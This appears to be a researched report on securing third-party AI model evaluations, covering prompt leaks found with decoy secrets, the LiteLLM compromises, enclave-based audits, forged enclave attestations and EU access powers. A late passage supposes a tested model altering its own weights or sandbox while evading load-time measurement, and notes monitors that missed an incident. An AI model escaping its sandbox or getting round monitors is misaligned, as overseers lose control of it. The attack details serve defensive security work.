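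Tom's Hardware reports that another group, Lapsus$, used the LiteLLM compromise to enter Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Mercor also handles data for AI developers, so Meta paused its contracts with the company, and several groups of people sued. The breach reportedly helped the Discord group find Claude Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware doesn't date the intrusion or specify which of Mercor's data stayed safe, but it doesn't mention any theft of weights.

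After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks (LiteLLM's *Security Update*, 2026), but in October attackers published another poisoned version. LiteLLM first said it believed the attackers had found access tokens in the logs of an internal gateway. Its later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), instead traced the attack to the master key for an experimental system, which was in a file someone had put in a public repository on 27 May. Staff flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.

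On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the system and extract a GitHub token. The system needed the token only to propose changes to code, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to everything LiteLLM kept on GitHub. The attacker used it to get two engineers' tokens. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a particular device, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger a release and the other's to approve it.

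The October attack is therefore weak evidence that intruders steal secrets from logs, although Claude Code's tendency to put tokens in responses remains a risk. It is better evidence of the risk from credentials that last too long and grant too much access, like the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 stole. The attacker also deleted records of the release process, which made the investigation harder.

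The malware searched LiteLLM's database for stored supplier keys, though researchers caution that this shows the attacker intended to steal keys, not that the attempt succeeded. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

### Two million decoy secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tracked what happens to prompts after customers send them. Between July and November 2026 he sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing decoy secrets. The decoys included web addresses that nobody else knew, fake logins and real keys to empty Amazon accounts. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider. Anyone who later used a secret must have learned it from that request.

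To distinguish leaks at resellers from leaks at hosts, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers. If resellers A and B forward requests to the same host, and people repeatedly use decoys sent through B but never those sent through A, the leak is probably at B. Moore also mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how services fetched images, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Hundreds of these routes included a system he couldn't identify.

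The most serious leaks were at three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys in late October and tested some within hours. Across the experiment, intruders ran tens of thousands of commands with decoy keys. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models and added their own user accounts so they could return. Some of the stolen requests had failed before reaching a model, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying traffic where it entered the host's systems.

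Cybernews reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging functions. Moore concluded that some resellers had passed data to people who then used the decoys. An outside evaluator who tests an openly available model through a cheap reseller could expose unpublished questions this way.

The third result concerns requests marked "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. Someone opened the decoy links in more than half of the requests that reached one Chinese developer from July to October, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no retention or no data collection. These rates show that the setting gave little protection at that developer. The higher rate for marked requests doesn't show that the setting attracted attention, since those requests may have taken different routes.

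### What the providers said

The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* identifies the developer as MiniMax. The links were opened from a connection in Singapore two to three days after Moore sent them, but only when the requests went to MiniMax's own cloud. Nobody opened the links when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves.

| Company | Explanation | Period |
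|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from prompts and opened some to check for threats | July to 22 October, in Moore's data |
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that handled requests for one DeepSeek model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
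| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

MiniMax's explanation fits the links opened in Singapore. The company says it kept no full conversations and has deleted the stored addresses, but a system that opens a link two days after receiving it has kept part of the prompt for that long. One link also appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. A security analyst asking colleagues about a suspicious link could have caused this, but MiniMax didn't address it. MiniMax also didn't address attempts to download private code mentioned in the requests, and Moore couldn't tell who had made those attempts.

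Atlas Cloud, a US company that offers MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

OpenRouter said that its own systems were not breached. It dropped three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach particular models, until they pass a check. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies the providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. OpenRouter also plans to use Moore's method permanently, which should catch more than relying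 on providers' written promises would.

### What the decoys can prove

If someone uses a random secret that Moore sent only once, a person or program almost certainly read it somewhere along that route. A leak from Moore's own computers would have affected every provider, not mainly a few. But one decoy can't show which company on the route leaked the secret. Comparing resellers narrows this down, though a reseller might secretly forward requests to a different host, and Moore couldn't identify every system.

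The decoys also reveal little about who used them or why. An IP address in Singapore identifies a network connection, not the person using it, and it is hard to tell whether a link was opened by a spy or a security scanner. Using a stolen key to add a user account is much harder to explain innocently.

If no one uses the decoy secrets sent through a route, that is only weak evidence that the route is safe. If Moore had spread two million decoys evenly over 2,000 routes, each route would have received 1,000. A thief who copied everything and tried 1% of the secrets would almost certainly have used at least one decoy. If the thief tried only one in 10,000, the chance of detection would be about 10%, and a thief who wanted the prompts for training a model might try none. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) rightly notes that the experiment doesn't show that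 all AI providers leak. The experiment also can't show how many real customers were affected, though Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied customers' requests too.

### How long to keep the records

If a service logs 10 million requests a day and keeps them for 30 days, an intruder who copies the archive once gets 300 million records. Keeping them for one day would limit the intruder to 10 million.

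Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays. Over ten days, the intruder can also copy 100 million new requests, which brings the total stolen to 400 million with the longer retention period and 110 million with the shorter one. The ratio between the two losses falls from 30 to less than four. Deleting logs quickly therefore works best against a single theft, such as a stolen export, and helps much less when an intruder on the host copies incoming traffic.

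Deleting everything in the logs would also hide misuse. In KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), researchers at Permiso Security describe thieves using companies' stolen Amazon credentials to run AI models. None of the companies had turned on full logging of prompts and answers, so they couldn't see what the thieves had done. Permiso then turned on logging and deliberately leaked one of its own keys. Thieves found it within minutes and made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Most were for sexual role-play, and some involved child abuse.

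Some misuse comes to light only months later. A one-day archive would have held no trace of Anthropic's testing incident from January 2026.

A service can reduce the conflict by deleting most of the text quickly and keeping times, account names and request counts for years, because these expose little of what customers wrote. If an automated check flags one request in 1,000, keeping only the flagged text for 90 days means storing 900,000 records instead of 900 million. This avoids most of the exposure, but investigators can't go back to text that the check failed to flag. That is a real loss for anyone investigating evaluations, since Anthropic's new monitors missed one of its known incidents.

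Investigators can also create new copies of secrets when they analyse the logs. When Hugging Face studied the July 2026 attack on its systems, it used an openly available model running on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the credentials in the attack data from leaving the company.

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased those chats within 30 days. The general duty to keep new records ended on 26 September. Under the same order, the service in the example would have built up about 1.4 billion records over those four and a half months, instead of 300 million.

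OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it. This limits the risk, but the archive could still be stolen. The order didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and answers. Apple similarly restricts what the servers in its private AI cloud can log.

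## Evaluation inside secure enclaves

The hosts in Moore's decoy experiment could leak prompts because they had to decrypt each request to answer it. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment meant to hide data and code even from whoever runs the machine. In an audit, an enclave could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's unpublished questions.

Evaluators want to hide their questions because a model that has trained on a test scores higher than its ability warrants. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Evaluators who use a developer's ordinary interface send the developer all their questions in plain text and rely on its promise not to keep them.

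### What the hardware does

An enclave runs on a server processor with extra security functions, which Intel sells as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, which disappears when the enclave stops. The chip uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

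Encryption alone doesn't show an outsider which program is running inside the enclave, so the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads. It signs these hashes, called measurements, with its private key to produce an attestation. For example, the agreed audit program might have the hash 7f3a (real hashes are much longer). If someone adds a line that copies the weights to another computer, the hash changes, say to c21e, and the developer refuses to send the weights.

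A matching hash is useful only to people who know which program it stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If someone has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose the change by compiling the published code and comparing hashes. The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are closed, so users still have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

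Two further measures prevent impersonation. Each user sends a new random number that the attestation must include, so nobody can present an old attestation as a current one. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the attestation. Only that enclave can decrypt what a user encrypts with that key.

### An audit, step by step

An audit of this kind has seven steps:

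1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will load the model, ask the questions and calculate the result.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and the chip measures each layer of software.
3. The chip signs the measurements. Both parties check the signature, the random number and the hashes.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and a decryption key that only this enclave can open. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
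5. The program runs the test.
6. A filter releases only the agreed result, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
7. The enclave shuts down, which erases its memory.

The order protects both sides, because neither hands over secrets until it has checked the attestation. The developer also doesn't need a separate promise from the evaluator to delete the weights.

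Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out six security goals for such a system:

| Goal | What it requires | How their design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | Others can tell which model the audit tested | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the audit | The attestation includes hashes of the test program and questions |
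| Confidentiality | The weights and questions stay secret | Each party encrypts its material for the enclave alone |
| Transparency | Outsiders can examine the setup | A public log holds the hashes, and anyone can rebuild the software |
| Statelessness | Nothing carries over between sessions | Each session starts a new enclave with blank memory and no disk |
| Output verifiability | A user can tell that an answer came from the audited model | Each answer carries a signature that links it to the model and its audit result |

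The last goal is to guard against a developer submitting one model for audit and selling another. A hash identifies the audited model, but someone must also measure the model on sale to check that it is the same one. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer also run its public service in enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than a single audit.

### What has been built

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time meant running the model on ordinary processors without a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, and put 500 prompts to it from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but slowly. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. By the prices they list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and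 $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. (Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches their run on ordinary processors *without* an enclave.)

The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. The design includes a signed statement proving that a compressed model came from a particular full one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one. Someone would still have to test whether the two models behave alike on dangerous questions.

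GPUs with their own enclave functions have since removed most of that slowdown. In 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar subjects from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test. Its earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

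The pilot ran into trouble with the first of the seven steps. Both sides' programs may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list allows adding two grids of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. For Gemini, this would have meant rewriting Google's code to use only open-source components, which the team judged too large a job. AVERI therefore accepted that some proprietary code ran without inspection.

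Trask and colleagues admit two other gaps. Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system builds, because doing so requires private signing keys, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The weights stayed on Google's machines, so the enclave mainly served to hide the evaluators' questions from Google, but the evaluators had to rely on Google for much of that protection.

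Even so, the pilot protected the questions better than an ordinary interface would have. They were much less likely to end up in a log by accident and then in training data, and Google would have had to subvert its own security products to take them on purpose. Anyone who suspects deliberate cheating would want another company to host the enclave, or at least to verify the attestation.

Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review delayed the pilot more than computing overhead did. They give the overhead as under 5%, but they took that figure from NVIDIA and didn't measure it themselves.

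### Looking inside a sealed model

Both of these systems ran ordinary question-and-answer tests. For audits that need activations or gradients, the enclave has to release some of the model's internals but not its weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined how to secure such access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* develops the idea into an architecture that combines enclave hardware, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", and an egress pipeline that limits what leaves the enclave. The interface gives evaluators a standard way to request signals from inside the model without receiving its parameters.

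Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has published a design with similar controls, for which it used enclaves from the company Tinfoil. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the design lets an evaluator record activations, change them to steer the model, see which parts of the model handle each token, and compute gradients for the input.

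*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also offers three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that more developers will agree to take part. Security in any such arrangement depends heavily on who hosts the enclave. If the developer hosts it, the weights are about as safe as they were before, and the evaluator relies on the hardware to keep its questions secret. If the evaluator hosts it, the developer relies on the hardware to protect the weights. An independent host has less reason to attack either side, but both must trust its staff and the security of its buildings.

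Opinions differ on how ready this technology is. The architecture's own analysis calls the enclave hardware production-ready and the instrumentation interface a concrete design that still needs to be implemented and tested. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between confidential-computing demonstrations and production systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that developers have not deployed as much secure auditing infrastructure as is technically possible. According to OpenMined, a European pilot with a leading developer was still a proposal in autumn 2026.

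### The GLM-5.1 trial

Pour Demain has tested an important part of evaluation inside enclaves. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as the model runs. It also demonstrated its access controls. This was a big advance on the 2025 prototype, when, according to the paper on that prototype, enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

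McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this kind of run 33% to 38% slower. The baseline is the same setup with the enclave functions switched off:

| Setup | Enclave off | Enclave on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording switched off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording switched off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

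The times, and so the 38%, appear to come from a second model that the post doesn't name. The figure for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%.

The slowdown occurs because vllm-lens has to switch off the "recording" in the table. The server's main processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token. To save time, the serving software normally records this sequence once and then replays it with a single command per token. vllm-lens consists of small programs that run on the main processor between steps, and a replay would skip them. With recording off, the processor goes back to sending instructions one by one.

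In an enclave, the hardware encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU, so each transfer takes extra time. The enclave added about 0.05 seconds to the unnamed model's time with recording on and about 0.53 seconds with it off. The second row of the table shows that, without vllm-lens, switching off recording accounts for most of this increase. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching it off only for the layers the auditor wants to see.

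The baseline already includes a larger slowdown than the enclave's, because switching off the recording makes the model about 3.5 times slower. With the enclave added, the model is almost five times slower than in ordinary serving (2.168 seconds compared with 0.445). An auditor who wants activations faces most of that slowdown with or without an enclave. In such an audit, the enclave would stretch 20 days of computing to about 27, which is tolerable for an evaluation but would be expensive for a public service.

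### Measurements on newer GPUs

The results for ordinary serving vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most queries on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and nearly none for larger models and longer texts. For the newer Blackwell generation, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs with and without an enclave on the same B200 machine and found that the enclave reduces throughput by a few percent if engineers configure the software correctly. NVIDIA also claims minimal overhead for Blackwell.

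A less encouraging paper, hosted by Phala, a company that sells enclave computing, found that models that use all their weights for every token produced text 13% to 22% more slowly inside an enclave on the B300, also a Blackwell chip. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, slowed by up to 25%. GLM-5 is a model of this kind and uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The paper also found that, with the same software, the relative loss rose from about 10% on a smaller GPU to about 26% on the faster B300. Faster chips shorten the computing time but not the time needed for encrypted transfers between processor and GPU.

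These figures are compatible because the overhead depends largely on how often data has to cross and how well engineers have tuned the software. Data crosses often in an audit that copies out activations. Newer GPUs may therefore do little to reduce the overhead of deep audits, and could even raise it, unless tools like vllm-lens change.

### How much may leave

An auditor can use activations only if some information about them leaves the enclave, so the developer has to decide how much data to let out. Suppose the limit is 1 GB a day. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 GB, so an intruder who used the whole limit to copy out weights would need 744 days. In a 20-day evaluation, the intruder would get less than 3% of the model.

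The same limit still allows some research. In a layer with a width of 8,192 and 16-bit activations, each token produces about 16 KB, so 1 GB a day is enough for that layer's activations on about 61,000 tokens. That covers 100 transcripts of 600 tokens, and Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors worked well with that many transcripts and one layer. An auditor who wanted all the layers of an 80-layer model would get only about 760 tokens a day.

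However, a volume limit doesn't account for how revealing the data are. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the activations and logits for 8,192 tokens come to about 1.8 GB, or two days' allowance, and could be enough to solve for the model's last layer by the method described earlier. The evaluator's secrets are also far smaller than the developer's. A test of 500 questions at 200 bytes each is 100 KB, so a limit that keeps the weights from leaking for two years would still allow the whole test to leak 10,000 times a day.

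Limiting the form of the output works better for small secrets. A Google design for general computing in enclaves releases only measurements that the operator has declared in advance, and limits each label attached to them to a few values. A label with 16 possible values reveals at most 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues' design returns a single overall result. If that result is a percentage with two decimal places, it has 10,001 possible values and carries about 13 bits. Even a program written to leak data would need about 450 billion such results to send out GLM-5.1's weights, though only about 60,000 to send out the 500 questions.

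An auditor could apply this to activations by running a lie detector inside the enclave and releasing only its score for each transcript. But the auditor must know beforehand what to look for. An auditor who suspects a problem but can't yet describe it needs to explore the raw activations, so the developer has to fall back on a volume limit and human review of outgoing data.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

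Apple applied strict output limits to a service for the general public, Private Cloud Compute, whose servers handle AI requests too demanding for the customer's own device. Most companies restrict privileged access to their running servers, but Apple designed these to have none, so that its staff cannot log in even to repair a fault. The servers can send out only the kinds of log entry that Apple has defined in advance. An entry might record that a request failed, for instance, but it has no field for the text of the request.

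*OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several such services, describes the other protections. The customer's device encrypts the request so that only the server running the model can read it, and the server keeps none of the data after answering. Another company relays the traffic, so that an intruder on the server can't link a request to an internet address. Apple also publishes its software images in a public log. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), it has released the source code for some components, including those for attestation and logging, and an environment in which researchers can start and inspect the software.

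These measures protect the customer's data from Apple and from anyone who breaks into Apple's servers. They aren't designed to hide the weights from an outside auditor, since Apple owns both the model and the machines, and customers get only answers. An enclave audit could adopt Apple's rules on logs and logins, but it would be harder to publish the software and remove access as Apple did. A developer may not want to publish the software that runs its best model, as the Gemini pilot showed, and an auditor exploring a model's internals wants much the same kind of access that Apple removed.

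*OpenPcc* objects that Apple makes the chips, certifies them and also runs the service, so outsiders can't independently check for a flaw or a dishonest insider at Apple. They can see which software is running but can't rebuild it from source. Although the paper promotes a rival design, a prototype in which Intel and NVIDIA certify the hardware and a different company runs it, its objection is sound and applies equally to Google's role in the Gemini pilot. The paper also mentions a 2026 attack that stole access tokens for Apple's AI service, which shows that an enclave doesn't protect the credentials people use to reach it.

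### Forged attestations

Separating the chipmaker from the host helps only if the chip can keep its private key from the host. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that some chips can't. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave) describes how they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

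The weakness lies in how the chips encrypt their memory. SC Media reports that the method is deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always looks the same once encrypted. An observer can't read a value but can tell when it recurs at that place. In a much simplified example, suppose a program writes the five binary digits of a secret key to the same place one after another, and the observer sees the encrypted values A, B, B, A, B. The key must be either 01101 or 10010, which leaves two possibilities out of 32.

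The researchers used this approach to extract attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' checks rated trustworthy. Anyone with such a key can sign false measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also used stolen keys to run AI programs outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's check.

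The consequences resemble those of the stolen Microsoft signing key. In an audit, the thief could present an ordinary computer as an enclave. The third step would succeed, and in the fourth the developer would send the weights and the decryption key to a machine that the thief can read. The thief could do this with a key from one genuine chip of the right type, without touching the server where the audit was supposed to run, but would also have to get the developer to connect to the wrong machine.

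AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. According to the forum post, Intel takes the same position, and an update to the chip's internal code can't repair the memory encryption. If so, existing servers will keep the flaw.

The risk from such an attack depends on who hosts the machine, because the attacker needs physical access to it, as SecurityWeek stresses. A large cloud company with guarded buildings and no stake in the audit is unlikely to tamper with its own servers. But if the host is the developer, the evaluator or a firm under pressure from a government, it already has that access, and enclaves are meant to protect against such a host. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from particular chips in a building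 it has inspected, but it then relies on the building's physical security, as it would without an enclave.

### Attacks through software

Other attacks need no physical access, and the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, researchers demonstrated attacks on Intel's TDX, and another attack, HyperTheft, used changes in encrypted memory to extract model weights. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that let an attacker load malicious internal code onto AMD chips.

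Manufacturers can repair many flaws of this kind with an update, and the attestation shows which version a chip is running. A developer can therefore refuse to send weights to an outdated machine, as long as somebody keeps the list of acceptable versions current. Updates do not stop TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, appeared 11 days before AMD's notice. It concludes that confidential computing can't secure an entire system on its own, and advises users to adopt it only where the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost. That seems the right standard for audits. An enclave on a cloud server adds a real obstacle for an intruder or a curious employee, but it doesn't justify giving up guards, contracts or limits on who may connect.

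### Administrators and the release of keys

An administrator may be able to get around an enclave's isolation without breaking it. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service. The attestation is accurate when the chip signs it, but an administrator can then log in and change the program. They recommend an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. In their setup, the party that starts the enclave has no special power except to switch it off.

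NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* gives similar advice to companies that run models in enclaves. Administrators should have no way to run commands inside the enclave and no debugging channel that exposes the model owner's secrets. If something breaks, they replace the whole enclave. The guide allows an emergency "break-glass" path with its own rules, provided it preserves confidentiality. A company that sets up this path has to protect it as a privileged interface, even if nobody ever uses it.

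The service that hands out the decryption key needs at least as much care. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a key broker that releases the model's key once the attestation satisfies a written policy. Someone has to update the policy's list of approved hashes with every software update. An administrator who can edit the list could approve a version of the program that writes the weights to a disk. The chip would measure that version correctly, and the broker would release the key. Requiring several people to approve each change, a practice discussed later, protects against one dishonest or deceived administrator.

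### Flaws in code that everyone approved

Attestation shows that the agreed program ran, but not that the program is safe or the test is good. For example, if the agreed code saves a crash report whenever a question is too long, and the report includes the question, the evaluator's questions leak even though both parties approved the code and the hashes match. A careful reviewer of the audit program might still trust a popular component that somebody else had altered, such as LiteLLM's poisoned release. With reproducible builds, everyone would have got the same hash for the poisoned version.

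Trask and colleagues' list of approved functions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Hidden code that can't open a network connection can still influence the result, which leaves the enclave. An evaluator's hidden code could encode a few bits of the weights in the last decimals of a score, and a developer's hidden code could change the model's answers to reveal a question. Limiting how much information the result can hold keeps such leaks small. The list also relies on the approved functions having no flaws.

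The choice of test also limits what an enclave audit can find. Schnabl and colleagues consider their prototype best suited to small, hand-made sets of questions. Tests of AI agents need tools and simulated networks, which must either fit inside the enclave or be reached through a connection out of it. Irregular's environments were dangerous because they had such a connection, which an enclave around the model would not have closed.

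Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests like these. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But the system they describe measures each layer of software as it loads. A model that exploited a flaw in a running program could change what the program did without changing that measurement. Stopping it would require a monitor that keeps checking during the test.

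## Access required by law, and whether the escrow argument applies

A developer that invites an evaluator can insist on an enclave, restrict what leaves it, or call off the test. It has less control when a regulator demands access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Because companies can't refuse, this power resembles the exceptional access that cryptographers have opposed since the Clipper chip.

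### What the Commission may demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are not enough to tell. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must issue a decision for each demand for access, stating the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions. The access can include source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may match what the company's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't set that as a limit. This goes further than AL3, Charnock and colleagues'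 deepest access level, which doesn't include the weights.

The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, but the provider may not impose technical limits that "materially impede" it. A developer could offer an enclave with a daily cap on outgoing data. The Commission could accept this or decide that the cap makes the evaluation useless.

The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This would keep the test questions from the developer, but it would also make an intruder with a stolen Commission credential harder to detect. The State Department noticed the theft of its email through logs. A narrower order could hide the questions while still letting the developer record when each session took place and from which network address. The regulation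 permits such an order but doesn't require the Commission to prefer it.

### Who may carry out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the experts' ownership and staff, and any contracts they had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may object to an expert if they give reasons.

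This could rule out some of the most experienced candidates. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with OpenAI, and METR also works inside Anthropic. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but doesn't ban experts outright for having them. However, an expert with no recent ties to any developer may have little practice in handling unreleased models securely.

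Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess that security before appointing them and can dismiss them if it fails. Article 78 of the Act also applies to them. It requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion works well for transcripts and test results but is less reassuring for weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

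The regulation says little about how Commission staff should protect their own logins. The question had come up earlier in 2026, when OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, a spokesman named three EU bodies that might receive access. When a journalist asked how they would secure it, he promised the necessary precautions but did not describe them.

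### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

Under that chapter, companies should bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company searched for evaluators and found none. The chapter also calls for evaluators to have suitable information security. For any interface that reaches unreleased weights, it calls for the company to authorise only the people and programs that need access, require more than a password to log in, review the interface's code for leaks, and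 make bulk copying harder, for example by limiting the rate of output.

These are sensible protections for an audit channel, but they bind the company, not the Commission. A company could tighten an interface under the Code and then have to loosen it under a Commission decision.

### How the powers have been used

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

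If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can move on to an evaluation under Article 92. No such evaluation seems to have been publicly reported by early December, so nobody outside the Commission can yet say how much access the AI Office will ask for in practice or where the evaluators will work.

### Access by agreement

Outside evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under the pledges both companies made in September. The table compares their terms with the Commission's powers.

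| | Commission, under Article 92 | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A binding decision | An agreement | Agreements with four organisations |
| Access | Up to weights, hosting machines and changes to the running system | Internal systems, roughly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Depending on the assessment, saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
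| Off limits | Whatever the evaluation doesn't need | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | In Apollo's case, whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
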